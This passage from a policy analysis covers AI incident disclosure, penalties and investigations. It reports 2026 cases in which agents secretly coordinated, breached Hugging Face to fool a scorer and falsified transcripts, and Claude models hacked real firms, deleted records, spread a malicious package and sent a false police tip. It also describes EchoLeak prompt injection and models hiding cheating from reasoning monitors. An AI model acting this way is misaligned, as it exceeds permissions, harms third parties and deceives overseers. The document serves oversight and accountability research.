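The economics of confession is simpler. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider someone who has caused harm and can either report it or hope to escape notice. People who report pay a certain penalty, *r*. Those who don't will pay a larger penalty, *s*, if the authorities find out, which happens with probability *p*. They will report only if

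*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

If the penalty for a hidden violation is 50 million dollars and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, a company will report the violation only if reporting lowers the penalty to 5 million or less. The discount for reporting has to be larger when discovery is less likely. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small, even where the chance of punishment was well below 100 percent.

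In their basic model, the penalty is the only cost of reporting. But a company that discloses an AI incident also has to pay lawyers and engineers and reassure its customers, some of whom may leave. The hypothetical example below includes those costs.

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $2 million. If the company stays silent, the incident still has a 10 percent chance of becoming public, and the company would then pay the same $2 million plus any penalties.

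| Rule | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | $2 million | 10% of $2 million = $0.2 million | Silence |
| $50 million fine for the incident | $2 million + $50 million = $52 million | 10% of $52 million = $5.2 million | Silence |
| $50 million penalty for concealment only | $2 million | 10% of $52 million = $5.2 million | Disclosure |

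Abolishing the fine for the incident helps, because it cuts what the company saves by staying silent from $46.8 million to $1.8 million. But the company still saves money by staying silent, which is a serious problem for the claim that freedom from punishment is enough to make companies candid.

A penalty for concealment changes the result because the company can avoid it by disclosing. The break-even penalty is 18 million dollars, since adding it to the 2 million gives 20 million, and 10 percent of that is 2 million. If the company also faced the 50 million fine for the incident, the break-even penalty would rise to 468 million. This is the best economic argument for combining a no-blame investigation with obstruction penalties, because a much smaller penalty for concealment is enough once blame is removed.

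A safe harbour, a promise of reduced or no penalty for those who report early and fully, could also work. In this example, the government would still fine companies 50 million for hiding an incident but would fine those that reported one no more than 3.2 million. A body with investigative powers only couldn't offer this by itself, since it has no fine to reduce.

The break-even penalty for concealment depends heavily on the chance of discovery. It rises from 18 million to 98 million dollars if that chance is 2 percent, and falls to 2 million if it is 50 percent. If customers' anger at the cover-up would cost a company that was caught an extra 18 million, it would break even without any legal penalty.

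Some companies would stay silent even with the right penalties. Kaplow and Shavell point out that people may underestimate the penalty or the chance of discovery, or not realise that they have done anything reportable. Others may know that they are unlikely to be discovered, for example a developer whose agent left no trace outside its own servers.

The example also leaves out how other people react, which can reverse the effect of a penalty. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. When the damages or the chance of being caught increase, the seller discloses less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller has said nothing about it. A penalty paid to the government would not compensate buyers,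 so this effect might not arise with AI incidents.

*No news is good news*, another theoretical paper, finds that the risk of lawsuits can make investors less suspicious of silence, presumably because they think a company with bad news would have been afraid to hide it. A strong penalty for concealment could likewise lead people to trust developers that report nothing, including the few that are hiding something.

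### Companies that reported their own violations

Bribery cases show how companies make this calculation. The United States offers leniency to companies that report their own bribes. According to Treasury & Risk's *Many Firms Loath to Report Bribery* (2012), Tyson Foods admitted bribing inspectors in Mexico and paid $5.2 million to avoid prosecution. In 2005, Wal-Mart opened an internal inquiry into suspected bribes in Mexico, then shut it down. It went to the authorities only in late 2011, after learning that *The New York Times* was investigating.

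Wal-Mart's behaviour fits Kaplow and Shavell's rule. Leniency had been available for years, but the company came forward when a newspaper had made discovery much more likely. Two companies are too few to show how common either choice is, but the same article reports that many firms keep quiet and plan to cooperate only if the government finds out.

Environmental regulation provides larger samples. Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives some penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. In return, according to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the companies commit to keep policing themselves. This safe harbour is closer to the AI case than NASA's system because it covers companies rather than individuals.

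*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) used a comprehensive data set on the policy to examine what led companies to use it. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed.

The finding about immunity supports no-blame investigation, since it suggests that companies, like pilots, are more candid when protected from punishment. The finding about enforcement suggests that protection works better when companies also think they might be caught. Neither finding comes from an experiment, and regulators may choose to inspect places that have more to report.

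*Corporate self policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, and concluded that regulators could do relatively little to encourage self-reporting. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies with known violations that had not used it.

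The choice of comparison group weakens that conclusion. Regulators often discover violations through inspections, so the companies that didn't report themselves had probably received more attention than typical companies, which would tend to hide any effect of inspections. Theory also predicts Short and Toffel's result, so it is probably nearer the truth, but the disagreement is a reason not to expect too much from inspections.

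A less disputed finding from the same comparison may matter more for AI. Companies tended to use the policy to disclose breaches of reporting rules, such as missing paperwork, rather than more serious violations involving emissions or permits. Large companies used it more than small ones. A government could therefore receive many disclosures from frontier developers but learn little about the worst incidents, and the number of disclosures would then overstate how well the scheme worked.

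Companies that report themselves may be seeking goodwill rather than improving. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated self-reporting as a sign of good internal policing and moved enforcement resources away from companies that did it. The study also found that these companies went on to comply better with the law, which suggests that most of them deserved the lighter treatment.

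In an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but they found no evidence of this for facilities with a history of problems, only for those with clean records. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every company that reported itself would therefore wrongly relax it for the companies it most needed to watch.

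### Which premises hold for AI companies

Fear of sanctions probably keeps some facts about AI incidents hidden. The Environmental Protection Agency's experience suggests that companies respond to immunity, and AI developers now have the FTC's investigation to worry about. Engineers are likely to fear their employer instead. Most have no licence for a government to suspend, so a waiver like the FAA's would do little for them. A ban on dismissing people who talk to investigators, like the one in Japan's Consumer Safety Act, would help them more.

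An investigator would struggle to remove a company's fear of sanctions. NASA could believably promise pilots protection from punishment because they mainly feared one agency, and that agency agreed to the promise. A frontier developer may face federal and state authorities, regulators abroad and private lawsuits. Congress could stop American agencies and courts from using what a company told an investigator, much as existing laws protect some accident evidence, but it could not bind regulators in Europe or Japan.

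Japan has come closest to testing whether AI companies are more candid when they can't be punished. Its Cabinet Office had no power to punish them, yet some did not cooperate. They may have feared that their answers would reach regulators elsewhere. If so, one government's promise not to punish may do little to reassure an international company.

The least convincing premise for AI is that companies freed from the fear of sanctions would have no other reason to withhold information. Airlines have few secrets about how they land aircraft, and an accident at one can frighten passengers away from all of them. An AI developer might have to explain a training method that its competitors want to copy. Keeping the evidence confidential would only partly help, because there are so few frontier developers that competitors might work out which one it came from.

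Disclosing an incident will usually cost an AI company more than staying silent unless concealment carries a penalty or discovery is likely. Existing penalties look small; California's maximum is 1 million dollars. Under the worked example's assumptions, with a 10 percent chance of discovery, that penalty would make disclosure worthwhile only if disclosing cost the company less than about 111,000 dollars. Disclosing a serious incident would probably cost a frontier developer far more than that in engineers' and lawyers' time alone.

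Raising the chance of discovery may be easier than raising the penalty that far. Protecting engineers could therefore change what companies do, because if an engineer can safely tell an investigator about an incident, her employer has to assume that she might. In the worked example, if this protection raised the chance of discovery from 10 to 50 percent, the penalty needed to make the company speak would fall from 18 million dollars to 2 million.

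## What AI companies have disclosed about their own incidents

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of what their models had done, often without a clear legal duty to do so. These disclosures are surprising if reporting an AI incident usually harms a company more than staying silent. Who discovered each incident, how soon the company disclosed it, and which facts it gave only later help show how candid the companies were.

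### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

The breach began with a test of hacking skill. In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal prototype. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw did not let anyone in.

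OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out what the flag for each exercise should be, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had apparently never set up such a check.

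About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some also falsified small parts of their transcripts. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

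### How the facts came out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes what followed. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to check whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI found evidence against its own agents the next day. It publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

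OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly, within about a day of finding out. By then silence would have been risky, because Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and might well have traced the agents to OpenAI. Its disclosure fits Kaplow and Shavell's rule that people report when they expect to be caught just as well as it fits a culture of openness.

The rest of the story came out over the next five weeks.

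| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Someone had broken in |
| 21 July | OpenAI, first notice | Its models had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems |
| 29 July | Hugging Face, technical account | Code and other evidence from its own systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI, talk at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had used secret message boards since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems went on after 13 July |
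| 26 August | OpenAI, 37-page report | The company had missed early signals, and its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, 91-page report | How many agents took part, how they organised themselves and why they joined |

According to the news site Nukta, OpenAI disclosed three more incidents days after its first notice and paused its testing while it strengthened its sandboxes.

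In a letter to Anthropic, the Democratic congressman Casar (2026) points out that OpenAI admitted in its August report that an internal team had seen the models' unauthorised communication as early as late May and that nobody had escalated it. If someone had, OpenAI's managers could have acted six weeks before the attack.

OpenAI may not have been hiding this in July, since its investigation was still under way and it may have needed time to connect what one team saw in May with what happened later. The team's failure resembles that of the hospital staff who didn't report harmful events because they didn't think they needed to. A promise of immunity does little to get a company to disclose a problem its managers haven't heard about.

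OpenAI's report also has gaps. Forlini notes that it omits the specific prompt researchers gave the agents, and that OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. Unlike Hugging Face's account, the report contains no code. It also includes none of the agents' messages, although OpenAI's staff had shown some at Black Hat. An engineer at another company would probably learn more from Hugging Face's account, even though Hugging Face saw the attack only as a target.

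### The terms of the outside investigation

METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Two of its employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. In their first report to the company, they raised questions about how it had put together the data it gave them, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second report, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a much fuller set. After six days over three visits, they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI may have done this out of scientific interest, but it also knew that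 the investigators were going to publish, and a public complaint about missing data would have looked bad.

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal it?
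6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

In an earlier proposal for such investigations, METR had suggested questions much like the first six, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Everything else was out of scope, including the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the internal prototype, the main model involved, to see how it would behave in other circumstances.

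OpenAI could redact anything not already public. In return, the investigators kept the right to describe the terms of their work and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. They reported that it had not. OpenAI also let them quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. Their private report to the company contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others.

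A footnote in the report describes an influence on its writing that may matter more than any of these limits. METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies and doesn't want to give them reasons to keep bad news to themselves. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also praise OpenAI as "very forthcoming" and call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

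Critics reply that an investigation on these terms isn't independent. Some argued online that agents had begun coordinating before the period under review, so METR should have asked OpenAI to extend that period and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

The critics are right about the most sensitive questions. The agents set up the message board behind the attack on 8 July, so the investigators could follow the attack from the beginning. But they could not examine why agents had been building such boards since May or what OpenAI's staff did about it, both of which bear directly on the company's responsibility. The investigators seem to have reached their own conclusions while depending on OpenAI for evidence and for permission to ask questions.

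Their praise also deserves some weight. OpenAI twice gave the investigators more than it had promised, when a company that wanted to limit the damage could have stopped after the first two days.

An official with compulsory powers would not have to worry about being invited back, but one who could only request information might worry as much as METR did and soften a report for the same reason.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

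OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for incidents of its own. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, though it had trouble reaching one of them, and published its account on 30 July.

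In each case Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the exercises. One version of Claude broke into a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of the company's data. Another uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. A third broke into an unrelated company, worked out that the target was real and stopped.

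Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's first notice. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April, so Anthropic might well have been able to keep them secret. It did have something to gain from disclosure, because it could present its incidents as milder than OpenAI's. Its post listed the differences and described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends.

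On 9 September Anthropic published a longer analysis that corrected the July account in several respects:

- There had been a fourth incident, in January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found them in August while assembling evidence for METR.
- Anthropic had been wrong to rely so heavily on Claude's own statements that it believed it was in a simulation. It now thought that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless.
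- In July Anthropic had taken some comfort from the newest model's decision to stop. When researchers reran that model from various points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.
- The model that broke into the company with the matching name had also deleted records. The July post had mentioned the data it reached but no deletion.

Anthropic volunteered these corrections and explained that it had rushed its first analysis to disclose quickly. That is a fair excuse, because an early account lets victims protect themselves and prompts other developers to search their own records, even if parts of it are wrong. But each correction made the incidents look worse than they had in July. This may not have been deliberate, since a company describing its own failure will often find the kinder explanation first. Either way, an investigator should treat a developer's first account as provisional.

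Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

#### Questions that Anthropic did not choose

Anthropic disclosed less to an inquiry that could only request information. Casar, who as a single member of Congress can't issue a subpoena, wrote to the company on 10 August with a list of questions and a request for its logs. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a follow-up on 2 September, Casar complained that it had released no logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. He had asked how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

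A week later Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident. The company had found it at some point in August, so it is unclear whether the company already knew about it when it answered Casar. The September analysis also gave results of experiments that Casar had complained were missing, and Anthropic published the full transcript of the incident involving the malicious package.

Casar's letter gives only his side, and he wanted the company to look bad. Even so, Anthropic was evidently more open about incidents it chose to describe than about questions from others. The question an investigator would most want answered is how often models leave their containers, because a count would show whether the published incidents were rare.

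#### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation on broader terms than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's September analysis, METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it needs. As of early December 2026, METR did not appear to have published any findings, so it is too early to tell whether better access will lead to a more critical report.

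A smaller METR review shows how much such terms can vary, even with the same company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have known it existed.

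Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Because it ran the test, it could report the incident from its own knowledge, without relying on Anthropic to disclose it.

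### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), covers smaller matters. It describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites or got round restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local governments. Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

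Much of the detail came from the agencies that received the submissions. A State Department official said that a Claude model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August, and that the department had processed none of them. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports both statements. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and that Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal tests.

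Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September and told the government on 8 and 9 October. It judged that they had "minimal real-world impact", while the White House called them an "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a visa form that nobody processes does little damage, but the department that receives it would still want to know that the applicant did not exist.

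The case shows how much a developer's severity threshold affects which incidents come to light. A search for incidents as serious as the July ones could have missed the visa application, and an official who asked only about serious incidents might never have heard of it.

### Where the law required a report

#### California

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of event:

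- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

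The law counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. California officials said the July breach fell below the reporting threshold.

That is easy to accept for the first three kinds of event, since nobody was hurt, but the fourth is more debatable. Agents did falsify parts of their transcripts, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not of deception. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that wrote about tampering were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. It is unclear whether that counts as deceiving the developer and whether it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against reporting it. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July also involved no reported injuries.

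A mandatory report might not have informed the public, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Outsiders therefore learned a good deal more from OpenAI's voluntary account than they would have from a mandatory report.

#### The European Union

OpenAI did notify the European Union. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a code of practice that gives them five days from learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach to make a first report.

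This suggests that a broader duty can produce a report where a narrower one does not, but the evidence is weakened by two facts. OpenAI had already publicly accepted responsibility, so notifying the EU revealed little that it could still have hidden. It is also unclear whether the duty applied, because the Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and one of the models involved was an internal prototype. OpenAI may have reported because it thought the law required it, or because reporting was safer than arguing about the exemption.

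The threat of a fine was also fairly remote. The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, nearly two weeks after OpenAI's first notice.

#### The White House

Anthropic's October disclosure led a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to say that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, a process it called "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this demand or penalize companies that failed to disclose incidents.

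The statement mentions a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading developers, but it doesn't cite a statute. It also doesn't define an incident, so a company can't tell whether a blocked attempt to leave a sandbox would count. The demand may still influence companies that want government contracts or fear new legislation. Legally, the demand looks closer to Japan's request for cooperation than to California's law.

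The task force also told Anthropic that it expected the company to be fully transparent with the public, but the affected organisations had asked Anthropic not to name them. A workable reporting law would need to distinguish what a developer tells the government from what it tells the public.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash even though they could punish the company severely. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

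Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the day after the incident. Cruise's staff planned to show officials the dragging by playing the full video, so they did not mention it aloud. Poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it. The Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended with the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency.

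On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in California, citing safety and misrepresentation. A standing federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and Cruise's first written reports had left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in a consent order in September 2024. That November, in an agreement with the Justice Department to avoid prosecution, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

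A supporter of no-blame investigation could plausibly argue that Cruise kept quiet because it feared for its permits, but Quinn Emanuel's explanation was more complicated. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a preoccupation with correcting press reports that the Cruise car had caused the original collision. It did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive, although the company's later admission to the Justice Department fits poorly with that conclusion.

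The Cruise case is also evidence against relying on penalties alone. Cruise had a clear duty to report, knew the important fact and faced regulators who could close its business in the state, yet it still left the fact out. Its fines were mostly for the false and incomplete reports rather than the crash, so penalties for obstruction also failed to deter it. They may work better on a company that has seen what happened to Cruise.

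The omission was exposed by a recording that several agencies could request. After the Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the missing footage, it requested the full video and received a copy on 13 October. In most AI incidents, only the developer has the equivalent of that video.

### How quickly companies found and disclosed incidents

| Incident | First known event | When the company knew | When the public learned |
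|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 2026 (message boards from May) | 20 July, though a team saw messages in May | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic's web forms | May 2026 | Late September | 9 October |
| Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | By the next day | 24 October, from a regulator |

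In 2026, the long delays in disclosure came before the companies had discovered the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic usually published within days or weeks of finding an incident, but Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents and at least six months to find the fourth. In these cases, a promise not to punish would have led to disclosure only slightly sooner, while searching the transcripts earlier could have sped it up by months.

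The searches depended on luck. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion, OpenAI's disclosure followed, and that disclosure led Anthropic to look at its own records. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, as the organisations that Claude entered missed theirs, perhaps none of these incidents would have become public that summer.

Both companies could expect lawsuits and official investigations when they disclosed their incidents, and the FTC later demanded documents from both. Their disclosures show that a developer will sometimes report an incident despite the risk of punishment. This evidence can't establish whether developers would report more without that risk, since nobody has observed the same companies in that situation. The Cruise case shows only that the risk doesn't guarantee a full account.

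Any list of published AI incidents will make the industry look more open than it is, because it leaves out the companies that didn't disclose theirs. If ten developers each had a serious incident and only two published it, outsiders would see two candid companies and wouldn't know that eight others had said nothing. Outsiders can't tell how large this distortion is by counting the published incidents.

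Incidents that outsiders discover are therefore especially useful evidence, because an investigator can check whether the company already knew. Cruise already knew about its incident, but OpenAI apparently did not know about the attack on Hugging Face, although one of its teams had seen the agents communicating weeks before. A few more such cases would test candour better than many more voluntary reports, because companies do not choose which incidents outsiders discover.

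## What information investigators of a frontier AI incident need

Investigators of an AI incident need to find out what happened, why the AI system did it, which safeguards failed, what managers knew, and whether the developer's fix will work. The developer holds most of the evidence, and some of it exists only if someone decided to keep it before the incident.

Two frameworks can help investigators decide what to collect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation investigators use to trace human error. METR published another framework in July 2026, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent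 researchers leading or reviewing the work. Both frameworks concentrate on the AI system. The question about managers comes from the older practice of accident boards and consumer agencies.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Who holds it | Power that obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Transcripts, tool logs, network logs | The developer, the victims, and cloud or testing companies | A request, for most victims; compulsion, for a reluctant developer; an earlier duty to keep logs |
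| Why did the system do it? | Written reasoning, the model itself, training data and training environments | Usually the developer alone | Compulsion, with an express right to run the model |
| Which safeguards failed? | System documentation, records of changes, monitoring alerts | The developer, sometimes a testing company | A request, for general documentation; compulsion, for alerts and failed tests |
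| What did managers know? | Internal messages, records of decisions, interviews | The developer and its staff | Compulsion of documents and testimony, with protection for staff who talk |
| Will the fix work? | New tests of the repaired system, records of later incidents | The developer | A request, if the developer wants to prove its fix works; otherwise compulsion |

### Transcripts, logs and documentation

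An agent reads its instructions, writes some reasoning, issues a command and reads the result, then repeats this until it finishes or runs out of time. The transcript records each step, so investigators usually need it first.

A record of the model alone can mislead investigators. Ordinary software, known as scaffolding, passes instructions to the model, carries out its commands and returns the results. If the scaffolding cuts off an error message, a coding agent may seem to have ignored a bug that was never reported to it. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers log the inputs and outputs of every component.

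Tool logs record activity in the tools an agent uses to act, such as a web browser, a programming environment or a bank account. They can supply facts missing from the transcript, such as the contents of a shopping basket before the agent paid. Network logs record which computers exchanged data and when. Investigators can check the transcript against network logs if a separate machine writes those logs.

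Some of these records belong to other organisations. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. That laboratory may therefore have records that Google lacks. Victims usually have good reason to share what they know, so an investigator without compulsory powers should probably start with them.

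System documentation covers the exact version of the model, its settings, the system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gave it) and a log of what the developer changed and when. Sometimes the change log is nearly enough to identify the cause of an incident. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI traced this to a change to the system prompt.

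Developers have to keep all this evidence until investigators ask for it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered to store nothing by default for some approved customers.

A thirty-day retention period looks too short for serious incidents. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and Anthropic detected it only in late September. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that developers extend when an investigation becomes necessary, with longer storage from the start for agents that do riskier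 work. The longer initial storage matters more, because a developer that hasn't noticed an incident has no reason to extend the default period.

### Finding out why the system did it

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors occur when the agent, working under these conditions, overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly, or carries out a sound choice badly. "Cognitive" here describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

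Ezell and colleagues use the case of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Outsiders could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues argue that to judge whether the fix was adequate, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

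Written reasoning is often the best clue to why an agent acted, but it does not always match the process that produced the action. Training can also make it less useful. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models that lost reward for writing about cheating learned to hide what they were doing. Investigators should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on its written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid such training.

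Investigators need to know whether the model meant to defy its developer, because this affects what the developer should do next. A simple text filter may be enough to stop a model that went wrong by accident, but a model that was deliberately evading controls will get round the filter too. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for follow-up investigations and points out that a bad action alone does not show whether the model meant to defy its developer.

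#### Running the model again

Investigators need to run the model to test an explanation of the incident. Its output is partly random, so an agent may behave differently when given the same task twice, and investigators can't tell from one transcript whether its behaviour was typical.

Suppose investigators think that agents joined an attack because other agents asked them to. They could restart the model from the point where it read those requests, running it 100 times with the requests and 100 times without them. If it joined the attack in, say, 80 runs with the requests and 10 without, the requests probably mattered a great deal. If the figures were 80 and 75, investigators should look for another cause. Anthropic's September experiments used a similar method and overturned part of its first account.

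To run a fair test, investigators need the same version of the model, the same scaffolding, an accurate copy of the environment, and the same settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A newer model is a poor substitute because further training may have removed the behaviour or made it worse.

#### Examining the training

Repeated runs can show what triggers a behaviour but not how the model acquired it. To learn that, investigators may need access to the training data and the training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives rewards. METR's framework would let outside researchers search this material with classifiers, AI tools that flag a described kind of event, to learn how often similar incidents occurred during training. If a model had often cheated on practice tasks and received high scores for it, that would be a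 likely source of the behaviour.

The suspect data would still be only a likely source of the behaviour, since thousands of other things happened in training. A stronger test is ablation, in which researchers train another copy of the model without that data and see whether the behaviour disappears.

Investigators may not be able to identify the cause of an incident from the change log alone. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had caused the problem in combination. To confirm such a suspicion, a developer would have to train versions of the model with different combinations of the changes. Retraining a frontier model from the beginning would be extremely expensive, so investigators would probably repeat only a late stage of training, or use a smaller model, and accept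 a less certain answer.

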